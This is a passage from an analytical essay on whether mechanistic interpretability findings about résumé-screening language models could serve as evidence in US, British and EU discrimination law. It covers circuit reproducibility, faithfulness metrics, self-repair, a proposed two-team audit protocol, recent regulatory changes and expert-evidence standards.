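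More data can reduce disagreement that comes from noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran circuit searches on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, and the circuits overlapped by 56 percent on average. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a single connection's effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. Fast approximations, which researchers use because exact patching is slow, often raised the standard deviation above the average. Circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small, which is discouraging for tracing routes in the much larger models that employers use.

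The circuit also depended on the settings. In one test on the instruction-tuned version of Llama, the researchers changed how they combined scores across prompts and what they substituted for removed activations, and the new circuit overlapped with the old one by only 8.6 percent.

Experts can even disagree about how good a given circuit is. The usual measure is faithfulness, the share of the model's behavior that remains when a researcher disables everything outside the circuit. If the full model scores the right name 2.0 logits above the wrong one, and the circuit alone scores it 1.5 above, faithfulness is 75 percent. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reexamined the best-known circuit for the task that Mahale later used, for which its discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87 percent. Other reasonable ways of measuring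 faithfulness gave scores above 100 percent or below zero. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

Even the order of the arithmetic can change the faithfulness score. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's gives 89 percent, but calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 138 percent.

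Some of these choices also change what is being tested. Miller and colleagues point out that setting activations to zero tests for everything the model needs to produce a name at all, whereas replacing them with an average from similar sentences tests only how it picks the right name. In a hiring audit, zeroing a head would remove everything it does with a résumé. Patching in its output for another name would remove only what differs between the two names, which is closer to what a discrimination claim is about. If one expert patched the head and an opposing expert zeroed it, a different result would not refute the first expert's finding.

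### Components that compensate for a missing one

A network can also compensate for a component's removal, which makes the component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text.

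They give a simple example. A head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, but when a researcher replaces its output with its output on unrelated text, the logit falls by only 0.2. The rest of the network has therefore made up the other 0.3:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's own contribution = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Part of the repair comes from rescaling, which requires no backup component. The model rescales the residual stream before calculating the logits, and removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda think this step may account for 30 percent of the repair. The amount of repair varied widely from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

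In a lawsuit, the plaintiff's expert could report that the head contributes 0.5 to a rejection, and the employer's expert could report that removing it changes the result by only 0.2. Both would be correct, because the rest of the network partly compensates when the head is removed. The employer's figure would be the better guide to whether removing the head would reduce the disparity, but it would not show that the head was unimportant in the original decision, when no compensation took place.

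### Different circuits that do the same thing

The best reply to Mahale is that disagreement about circuits may not matter. Makou and colleagues had five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a sequence of random words, and extracted 75 circuits for the task. They used the same method each time but varied how common the words were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. To check their tests, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests detected the difference.

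Distinctively Black names may be rarer in the training data than distinctively White ones. If so, separate searches on résumés with Black names and résumés with White names could produce different circuits even in a model that processes both in the same way. An auditor could easily mistake the two circuits for proof of different treatment. Testing each circuit on the other set of résumés could reveal the mistake.

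Mahale concludes that the circuits in the grid were not interchangeable. Two circuits agreed about 60 percent of the time on whether an example came out right, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.015. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because circuits that guess will agree only by chance, whatever their structure. For two circuits that are each right 95 percent of the time, a low kappa means only that their few errors fall on different examples. Makou and colleagues tested interchangeability more directly by also swapping internal activations between conditions, and found the activations interchangeable.

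The two studies are compatible. Makou and colleagues applied the same method to different inputs, choosing settings that balanced a small circuit against close agreement with the full model. Mahale varied the method and retained many circuits that performed badly. Together the studies suggest that competent analysts may agree about what a model computes but disagree about where in the model it does so. They therefore offer little support to an expert who wants to testify that discrimination occurs in particular heads.

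### Evidence on demographic bias

Few studies have tested whether internal findings about bias are stable. Chandna and colleagues found that the connections they traced changed with the wording of a sentence. The connections also changed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on text unrelated to the biased sentences, even though the bias stayed the same. If résumé screeners behave similarly, fine-tuning one on an employer's job postings could change the circuit without changing the bias.

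Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found more stability. They took sentences from a test of stereotypes about gender, race and profession, and added noise to the word that named the group. Then they restored the original activations at one layer and word position at a time, and measured how much of the model's preference for the stereotype returned. In three families of models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly the same layers and positions mattered before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Chandna and colleagues tracked individual connections, so the two results may differ because coarse patterns are more stable than fine ones.

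Yahia and colleagues also compared ten copies of a Pythia model that differed only in the random seed used for training. Overall bias scores differed by less than 4 percentage points on one benchmark, but scores for bias about physical appearance differed by more than 19 points. Even a reproducible finding about one model may therefore not apply to another model trained in the same way.

These experiments varied the model or the text, but they did not show whether another analyst would have reached the same conclusion. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) came closer by applying two search methods, one that selects components and one that selects connections, to the same sentences about professions. No published study appears to have had independent teams trace the same demographic bias in the same model. Tests of outputs also depend on their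 design, but when *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) regenerated its test materials with different random seeds, its estimates of hiring bias had an average standard deviation of only 0.64 percentage points and never changed direction.

### Narrower claims

A defender of internal evidence can avoid much of this problem by making a weaker claim. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* recommends that researchers report "a circuit" found by a named procedure, and say "the circuit" only if a second procedure with different assumptions confirms it. They should also report the share of test cases in which the claim holds.

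An expert can narrow the claim further and say only that an edit works, as Karvonen and Marks did when they removed race and gender directions from hiring models. Non-identifiability is much less of a problem for this claim, because a particular edit can reduce the gap by a certain amount on certain applications even if a different edit would have worked as well. Anyone with the model can also check the claim by making the same edit and counting the decisions.

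The result still depends on the analyst's choices, such as whether to move activations to zero or to the midpoint between groups. The effects of these edits are plausibly more stable than circuits, but this is unproven because nobody has run a grid like Mahale's on them.

There is better evidence that internal findings can hold up on new inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when a model would answer correctly. In one of their five tasks, the model had to judge whether an item's price fell within a given range. They first located the internal variables the model used on familiar prompts. They then changed the prompts, for instance by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and checked whether the model still computed those variables.

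The paper's best method ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably than earlier methods, by an average of 13.84 percent. On unfamiliar prompts, variables that played a causal role predicted correctness better than other internal features or the model's own confidence. The tasks had known right answers and did not involve demographic bias, so the result does not show that the approach would work for hiring. But it suggests a demanding test, in which an expert would use an internal measurement to predict which new applications will get a different decision when the name changes, and then change the names to check.

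### A protocol for two teams

A plaintiff and an employer could test a narrow claim together. Suppose the plaintiff alleges that a résumé screener penalizes Black-coded names, and that removing a race direction from its activations would cut the gap in interview rates by at least half. A convincing test would have five parts:

1. *A fixed plan.* Before anyone runs the analysis, the parties record the model version, prompt, settings, method and result that would count as success. Mahale went as far as drafting two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, and logged every later departure from the plan. The parties should also list reasonable alternative settings and agree to report the results for all of them.
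2. *Held-out applications.* The expert derives the direction from one set of résumés, while a neutral person keeps another set that includes different names, jobs and formats. The expert uses the second set only once, for the final test.
3. *Random controls.* The expert repeats the entire search 99 times with the racial labels on the names shuffled, including any tuning of settings. If the real direction reduces the gap more than all 99 of the others, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. This also gives the court an error rate to consider.
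4. *Error bars.* The expert reports a range for the effect, along with the share of jobs and résumé formats in which it appears. An expert who wants to name components must also repeat the search on resampled data. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 100 resamples and an average overlap above 80 percent. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.
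5. *A second team.* Another team gets the model, the question and the first set of résumés, but not the first team's code, direction or results. It designs its own analysis and tests it on the same held-out applications. The parties decide beforehand how close the two results must be to count as agreement.

A hypothetical example shows why the error bars matter. Among 1,000 held-out pairs of résumés, the unedited model favors the White-coded name in 90 and the Black-coded name in 40, a gap of 5 percentage points. After the edit, it favors them in 45 and 40, a gap of half a point. The reduction is 4.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.6 to 7.4 if the two gaps are treated as independent. The edit very probably helped, but the plaintiff could not yet be confident that it had cut the gap by at least half. More pairs would narrow the interval.

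Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time to extract all 75 circuits, so a second analysis of a small model would cost little compared with a lawsuit, though larger models would cost more. If both teams reduced the gap but named different heads, their experts could testify that removing racial information changes the screener's decisions, but not that the discrimination takes place in a particular layer.

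## What the law requires a party to prove

Experts might agree that removing racial information from a résumé screener changes its decisions, but whether this helps the plaintiff depends on the claim. Some of the main discrimination statutes require proof of a cause, an intent or a better alternative, and evidence about the model's internal causal routes could help prove each. None of them requires the plaintiff to trace the steps by which race or sex affected a decision.

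### What "because of" means

In a Title VII claim of disparate treatment, a rejected applicant must show that the employer rejected them "because of" a protected attribute. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained this phrase as a test of but-for causation, under which a factor is a cause if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. A decision can have several but-for causes. Suppose a model rejects an applicant with a Black-coded name and no degree, but would have accepted the same person with either a White-coded name or a degree. The name and the missing degree are both but-for causes, so the employer can't escape liability by pointing to the missing degree.

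A paired test on the applicant's own résumé applies this legal test almost literally, and tracing the name's route through the model adds nothing to the answer. The employer may object that a name is not a race. An example in *Bostock* partly answers this objection. If an application form has a single box for anyone who is Black or Catholic, an employer who rejects everyone who ticks it discriminates, even if it never learns any applicant's race or religion. The answer is only partial because the box is defined by race and religion, whereas a name is only associated with race. Internal evidence could narrow that difference by showing that a model treats a cue as a sign of race, as Karvonen and Marks's results suggested for historically Black colleges.

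Title VII also has a more lenient standard, which Congress added in 1991. A plaintiff can win by showing that race was a "motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors motivated it too. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court cannot award damages or order the employer to hire the plaintiff, but it can still declare a violation, issue an injunction and award legal fees. Suppose "no" leads "yes" by 0.6 logits when a résumé has a White-coded name and by 0.9 when it has a Black-coded one. The model rejects the applicant either way, so race was not a but-for cause, but it did count against the applicant. An auditor can see this in the logits without tracing a route. Whether a court would accept a shift of 0.3 logits as a motivating factor is untested. Age claims, and race claims under an older statute, Section 1981, require but-for causation.

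### Whose intent counts

Disparate treatment also requires intent, and a model has none. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, argue that an intent standard is unworkable for AI systems, because complex systems are too opaque for anyone to infer what a developer or user intended. A trace alone does not solve this problem. It can show that a model lowers the scores of applicants with Black-coded names, but perhaps nobody at the vendor or the employer knew or wanted this.

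Proving that a party knew about a disparity may not be enough to prove discriminatory intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court distinguished between adopting a rule in spite of its effect on a group and adopting it at least partly because of that effect. A vendor that discovered a racial gap and kept selling the model might have done so in spite of the gap. The vendor's emails and test reports would be better evidence of its purpose than the model's activations.

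Plaintiffs can get around this difficulty because an employer that adopts an openly discriminatory rule is liable whatever its motives. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery manufacturer had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court treated the policy as intentional discrimination although the company meant no harm. An employer would likewise be liable if it wrote down a rule subtracting three points for Black-coded names. A plaintiff could argue that a model with this effect is also the employer's rule, encoded in the model's weights. A trace might support the argument by showing that the names affected the output through a racial signal and not through, say, their length in tokens.

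The main obstacle is courts' narrow definition of racial classification. Banks and colleagues expect that courts would not treat a model that infers race from other information as classifying by race. They cite *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), in which the Supreme Court accepted that a prosecutor's reason for excluding jurors was race-neutral even though it might exclude a disproportionate number of Latinos. Justice O'Connor added that a reason can correlate very closely with race without being based on it. A plaintiff with a good trace would argue that the model's response to the name was based on race, and the employer would argue that "race" is only the expert's label for a direction in the activations.

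New Jersey's approach is more favorable to plaintiffs. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), state guidance treats a practice that is discriminatory on its face as disparate treatment even without intent. An employer can violate the law by using an automated tool to treat members of a protected class differently.

Route evidence could also help a plaintiff rebut the employer's explanation. When there is no direct evidence of intent, courts usually follow the three steps of *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The plaintiff makes a basic case, the employer gives a legitimate reason for its decision, and the plaintiff tries to show that the reason is a pretext. If the employer blames a lack of experience, an expert can change the applicant's name and see whether the same experience is now enough. If the employer relies on the model's written reasons, the expert can cite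 Karvonen and Marks, who found that such reasons may omit the cue that changed the decision. A jury may infer discrimination from a false reason, but it doesn't have to. An employer that honestly believed the model's explanation could argue that it was mistaken rather than lying.

These rules are the same whichever group the model disfavors. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected the extra burden that several appeals courts had placed on plaintiffs from majority groups. Most of the tuned models that Wang and colleagues tested favored women and Black candidates, so a White or male applicant may have a claim.

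### Identifying the practice that caused a disparity

A disparate impact claim requires no proof of intent, but the plaintiff has to identify what caused the disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most of the unskilled workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were not White, while most of those in the better jobs were. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough and that the workers had to isolate the specific practices responsible for it. Congress overrode other parts of the decision in 1991 but kept this requirement in 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k). Under that statute, a court may analyze the employer's whole decision-making process as one practice only if the plaintiff shows that its elements are not "capable of separation for analysis".

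The exception can make a large difference. Suppose an employer uses a questionnaire to reject some applicants and a model to choose among the rest:

| Stage | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 800 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 | 0.875 |
| Model | 300 of 800 | 210 of 700 | 0.80 |
| Whole process | 300 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 0.70 |

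The whole process fails the four-fifths rule, but neither stage does on its own. The plaintiff could still show that chance is unlikely to explain the gap at either stage, since the gaps are 5.2 and 3.1 standard deviations from zero. But a challenge to either stage would be weaker than a challenge to the whole process. If the employer kept records of who passed the questionnaire, the two stages are clearly capable of separation, and nobody needs to examine the model's activations to separate them.

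An employer might extend this reasoning to the model's internal parts, arguing that patching separates a model into heads or features, so the plaintiff must identify the ones that cause the disparity. A plaintiff without the model's weights could not do this.

The best answer is that the plaintiff doesn't need the exception, because the model is already a particular practice. An employer adopts or drops a whole model, not individual attention heads, and the court hearing the Workday case has called the company's recommendation system a unified policy. This view is also supported by a short memorandum, which the 1991 Act designates as the only legislative history that courts may use on this point. Under the memorandum, courts may treat functionally integrated parts of the same test as one practice, such as the height and weight requirements that Alabama used to measure the strength of prison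 guards. The components of a neural network are much more tightly integrated than those two requirements.

If a court applied the exception to a model's components, the evidence on reproducibility would help the plaintiff. Mahale found that defensible analyses of one small model usually disagreed about which components mattered. Components are hard to call "capable of separation for analysis" when analyses disagree in this way. But as tracing becomes more reliable, an employer could more plausibly argue that the plaintiff should have done it.

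Employers can also use causal evidence, because under the statute an employer that proves a specific practice does not cause the disparity doesn't have to justify that practice. In the example, the employer might try to show that the questionnaire accounts for the whole gap. But showing that the model's share of the gap arises from differences in education would not be enough to excuse the employer from justifying the model. A practice that rewards a qualification one group more often lacks still causes a disparity, as Duke Power's diploma requirement did.

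### Justifying the practice

Qualifications become relevant at the second step, where the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A path-specific estimate could show that 6 points of a 9-point gap run through education and experience. Whether the model gives those qualifications the right weight depends on how well its scores predict job performance, which the estimate does not measure.

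Banks and colleagues expect employers to rely heavily on predictive accuracy. They point out that when Congress passed the civil rights laws, barriers such as pointless tests caused both errors and disparities, so removing them often improved hiring and made it fairer. An accurate model may instead detect real differences that reflect past inequality, and reducing one disparity may then increase another or make the model less accurate. Disparate impact law gives courts little guidance on how to weigh these effects. Labeling each route as permissible or impermissible would clarify the choice, but a court would still have to make it.

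Internal methods are probably most useful at the third step, where the plaintiff can offer an edited model as a less discriminatory alternative without having to show which attention heads carried the name's influence.

### The Office of Legal Counsel's reading

The Justice Department's opinion of June 9, 2026 would change what a plaintiff has to prove at every step. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate impact is lawful only as a means of detecting likely intentional discrimination, because liability for unequal results alone would push employers to make decisions based on race. To avoid that, it reads the statute as follows:

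| Step | What the statute requires | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A particular practice causes the disparity | The practice itself caused it, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices; the plaintiff must allege facts showing this from the start |
| Business necessity | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose; ordinary selection procedures are presumed job-related |
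| Alternative | The employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice with less disparate impact | The plaintiff proves that the alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account |

The office presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements, among other procedures, are job-related. These are close to the two requirements that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The lower courts there found no discriminatory intent, but the office replies that there was at least a serious risk of it, because Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

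Causal evidence would matter more under this reading. For the model that selects 30 percent of White applicants and 21 percent of Black applicants, the traditional view lets the plaintiff begin with the whole 9-point gap. On the office's view, an employer could attribute the 6 points that arise through qualifications to unequal schooling, which it did not cause. The plaintiff would then depend on the 3 points that arise through names and addresses, and would need a path-specific estimate or a paired test to establish them. Evidence that the model uses a college or a neighborhood as a racial cue would also matter more if the case depended on whether the disparity probably reflected discrimination. But the office is concerned with the employer's intent, so the plaintiff would still have to connect the model's behavior to a choice the employer made.

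The office reasons that an employer that refuses an equally good alternative probably chose its practice at least partly because of the disparity. Karvonen and Marks's edited version of Mistral Small would come close to being such an alternative. But the office adds that the employer's judgment should prevail if an alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. An employer could easily show that the edited model's effectiveness is debatable, because nobody has tested how well it picks workers.

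### How far the opinion reaches

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Banks and colleagues note that it cannot override *Griggs* or the 1991 amendments, although an employer facing a private suit will probably ask the court to adopt the office's reasoning.

The opinion also does not address age discrimination, because age, unlike race, is not a suspect classification under the Constitution. The opinion therefore doesn't directly affect the nationwide collective action against Workday, which concerns age. Employers already have an easier defense to age claims, since they need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

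The federal government went further on credit in a second opinion, dated June 12, in which the office concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate-impact liability at all, as Banks and colleagues report. If courts agree, a rejected borrower suing under that act will have to prove disparate treatment. Mortgage applicants could still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court recognized such claims under that act in 2015.

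The EEOC had begun to withdraw from these cases before June. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports that at the end of September 2025 the agency stopped investigating charges based only on disparate impact, and that four states have recently written disparate impact into law. The agency's current enforcement plan gives priority to disparate treatment, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory explains in a note to employers.

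On June 29, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action and the related section of its compliance manual (EEOC, 2026). The guidelines had protected employers that considered race or sex in some decisions in order to improve opportunities for minorities and women. The commission found that the guidelines conflicted with the text of Title VII and later Supreme Court decisions.

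Since the EEOC rescinded its affirmative action guidelines, employers can no longer answer a discrimination claim by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Someone repairing a model can therefore no longer use that defense. The rescission does not overturn the Supreme Court decisions that allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes.

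The June vote did not change the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule and the standards for showing that a test is job-related. The Office of Legal Counsel considers those standards unlawful and objects to the 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of validation study. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected final action on the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the National Law Review noted that other agencies could continue to apply them. Without the guidelines, an expert could still calculate a ratio of selection rates but would have less official support for using 0.80 as the threshold.

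In October the commission also rescinded its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The attorneys general of fourteen states, including Massachusetts, New York, California and Illinois, take the opposite position. In their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, they maintain that disparate impact remains enforceable under federal and state law, and argue that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute by order or memorandum. They issued the guidance on September 17, 2026, and it covers lending as well as employment, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. Like the federal opinion, the guidance does not bind courts, and the attorneys general note that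 it creates no new rights or obligations. Still, it indicates that employers would take a risk by dropping their disparity tests. Former agency leaders have also called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports.

### When the repair is the alleged discrimination

An employer that tests its model, finds a racial gap and tries to reduce it may face a disparate treatment claim from the candidates who lose out. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had given its firefighters an exam for promotion, and White candidates did better than Black ones. The city discarded the results, partly because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence"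 that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

Banks and colleagues apply this reasoning to a screening model that selects White applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants. The employer might retrain the model on reweighted data, or switch to a somewhat less accurate model with a smaller gap. A court could regard either response as racial discrimination. They think the risk increased in April 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Louisiana v. Callais*. That case concerned voting districts, but its logic suggests that only an effort to counter intentional discrimination justifies taking race into account. Banks and colleagues oppose extending the decision this way, but warn that courts might do so, which would discourage companies from checking their own systems.

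The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral action intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. It also objects that employers have to study the racial effects of their practices to find out whether the Uniform Guidelines apply. The office does not call such a study unlawful, and measuring a racial gap does not by itself treat any applicant differently. But if the employer then changed the model, the results could become evidence of its purpose.

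Other scholars think the danger is smaller. Banks and colleagues cite Pauline Kim, who argues that correcting a model with race in mind can be done without classifying anyone by race. They also acknowledge that courts could read *Ricci* narrowly, because the candidates had already taken the exam after months of preparation. The decision allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. An employer that corrects a model before using it on real applicants therefore has a better defense than one that discards a ranking afterward.

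The type of repair should matter too. Adding points for Black-coded names would conflict with Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores by race, but removing a race direction from the model applies the same operation to every résumé. This resembles removing the names from résumés or holding auditions behind a screen. The Office of Legal Counsel lists "blind auditions" among the procedures it presumes to be job-related. An opponent could still object that the researchers used racially labeled names to find the direction and that the employer wanted to change the racial balance.

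Route evidence could help the employer answer that objection. If paired tests show that the model gives people lower scores because of their names, and an edit removes that effect, the employer can argue that it made the edit to end unequal treatment of individuals, not to reach a particular ratio. The argument is weaker if the gap arises entirely through education, because the employer would then be changing how it values a qualification to change the outcome. The distinction between routes may therefore be more useful for defending a repair than for proving the original violation.

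### Why British claimants need not explain the disadvantage

British law asks less of a claimant on this point. Under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, a claim of indirect discrimination has four elements:

1. The employer applies a provision, criterion or practice to everyone.
2. It puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage.
3. It puts the claimant at that disadvantage.
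4. The employer cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

*Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a test that civil servants had to pass before they could be promoted. The pass rate for Black and minority ethnic candidates was about 40 percent of the rate for White candidates, and nobody knew why. The Court of Appeal had required the claimants to explain the difference. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that claimants must show that the practice caused the disadvantage, but not why it did.

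A claimant challenging a résumé screener could therefore rely on the difference in selection rates without access to the model's weights. The employer could still defend itself against an individual's claim by showing that something else caused that person's failure. The court gave the example of a candidate who did not prepare for the test, or did not turn up. An employer might likewise show that the applicant lacked a required license and that the model would have rejected anyone without one. Rerunning the model with the license added would test this directly.

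The court decided a second case, *Naeem v Secretary of State for Justice*, in the same judgment. The prison service paid its chaplains partly by length of service. It had employed Muslim chaplains on salaries only since 2002, so on average they had shorter service and lower pay. The court accepted that the pay scale put them at a disadvantage even though the reason was innocent, but it upheld the finding that the scale was justified. In terms of path-specific fairness, the court counted the route through length of service toward the disadvantage and considered whether that route was legitimate only at the justification stage. The Office of Legal Counsel would instead exclude outside causes at the first step.

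Direct discrimination in Britain requires less favorable treatment "because of" a protected characteristic, and it generally can't be justified unless the characteristic is age. The claimant doesn't have to prove a hostile motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that charging a man of 61 was direct sex discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners. Pension age differed by sex by law, but names match ethnic groups only imperfectly, so a trace could help a claimant argue that a model responded to the ethnicity a name suggested and not to the name itself.

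### How an opaque system shifts the burden in the EU

In European Union law, an employer that cannot explain its own system may have to prove that the system does not discriminate. The rule comes from *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish case about pay. The company paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. Women earned 6.85 percent less than men on average, and workers could not tell how the company had calculated the supplements. The Court of Justice held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its pay practice does not discriminate.

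The court also held that an employer could reward seniority without any special justification, but could reward training or a willingness to work varied hours only if it showed that these mattered for the work. If the company used "flexibility" to mean the quality of a person's work, and this systematically disadvantaged women, it must have misapplied the criterion, because the court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. The same reasoning would apply to an internal "qualified" direction that gave one group lower readings on otherwise identical résumés.

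EU directives now shift the burden of proof in discrimination cases more generally, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired instead, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could count toward the presumption. A claimant might use *Meister* and *Danfoss* together against an employer that cannot or will not explain a screening model. However, *Danfoss* concerned current employees' pay, and applicants rarely have comparable figures for everyone who applied. If the burden does shift, the employer may need route evidence. To attribute a gap to legitimate criteria, it would have to show that names played no part, and a paired test would usually be the simplest way to start.

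### What the EU AI Act requires companies to document

The AI Act classes most systems for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. Annex IV sets out the technical documentation that providers of such systems must prepare. It includes:

- the general logic of the system and the main design choices, with the assumptions behind them
- what the system is designed to optimize, and the relevance of its parameters
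- the procedures and data used for testing, and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts
- the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used
- foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination

A provider could meet most of these requirements by testing outputs. It could address "general logic" and "the relevance of its parameters" with an internal explanation, but the annex does not require circuits or activation patching. Mahale's analyses often contradicted each other, so a regulator would have good reason to be cautious about accepting a single circuit as a description of a system's logic. Providers prepare the documentation for public authorities, so a rejected applicant has no general right to see it.

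Article 86 also gives a person significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the company that used a high-risk system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The company might explain that the model ranked the applicant low because of limited experience and that a recruiter followed the ranking. It need not describe the model's internal computations.

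The duties for high-risk systems in hiring and credit were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to December 2, 2027. The right in Article 86 applies only if a system is classed as high-risk, so in practice it may be delayed as well.

EU data protection law already gives people a related right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might satisfy the duty by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation describes how outputs change with inputs, and Karvonen and Marks's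 experiments show how much the findings depend on which inputs the company chooses to vary.

The AI Act also differs from the American trend on testing. It allows companies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to detect and correct bias. A European provider can therefore cite express legal authority for using such data, while an American employer might have to defend doing so.

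### State rules on testing and explanation

Since October 2025, regulations under California's employment discrimination law have treated evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a claim or a defense, which gives employers a direct reason to test their models. A court can consider the quality, scope, recency and results of the tests, and how the employer responded. The regulations also cover proxies, defined as characteristics closely correlated with a protected attribute. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years. An employer could offer an internal analysis as part of its testing, but the rules don't give it more weight than a paired test. Responding poorly to the results could also hurt an employer more than having no internal analysis.

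In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect, with a narrower law that applies from January 1, 2027. The original act would have required companies that use automated tools in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its replacement instead requires them to explain a tool's role after an adverse decision. Under the new law, an applicant who wants to prove discrimination will depend mainly on existing civil rights statutes.

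Illinois comes closest to prohibiting a particular route. Since January 2026, its human rights law has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. A paired test that changes only the zip code could show whether it affects the decision.

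## What it takes to get route evidence before a court

No discrimination statute requires a plaintiff to trace a route through a model, but either side may want to offer such a trace. A plaintiff could use one to support a proposed repair, and an employer could use one to argue that its model did not use race. To produce the trace, an expert needs access to the model, and the company that owns it will usually object. The judge must then decide whether to admit the trace.

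### The test for expert testimony

In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses. The side that calls a qualified expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

1. the expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods;
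4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging whether an expert's method is reliable. They are whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the relevant experts accept it. The court explained in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) that judges may choose the factors that suit the field.

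How route evidence fares depends on what the expert wants to say. Compare two statements about a résumé screener:

- The edit claim: "Removing this direction cut the gap on held-out applications from 5 percentage points to 0.5."
- The circuit claim: "This circuit is why the applicant was rejected."

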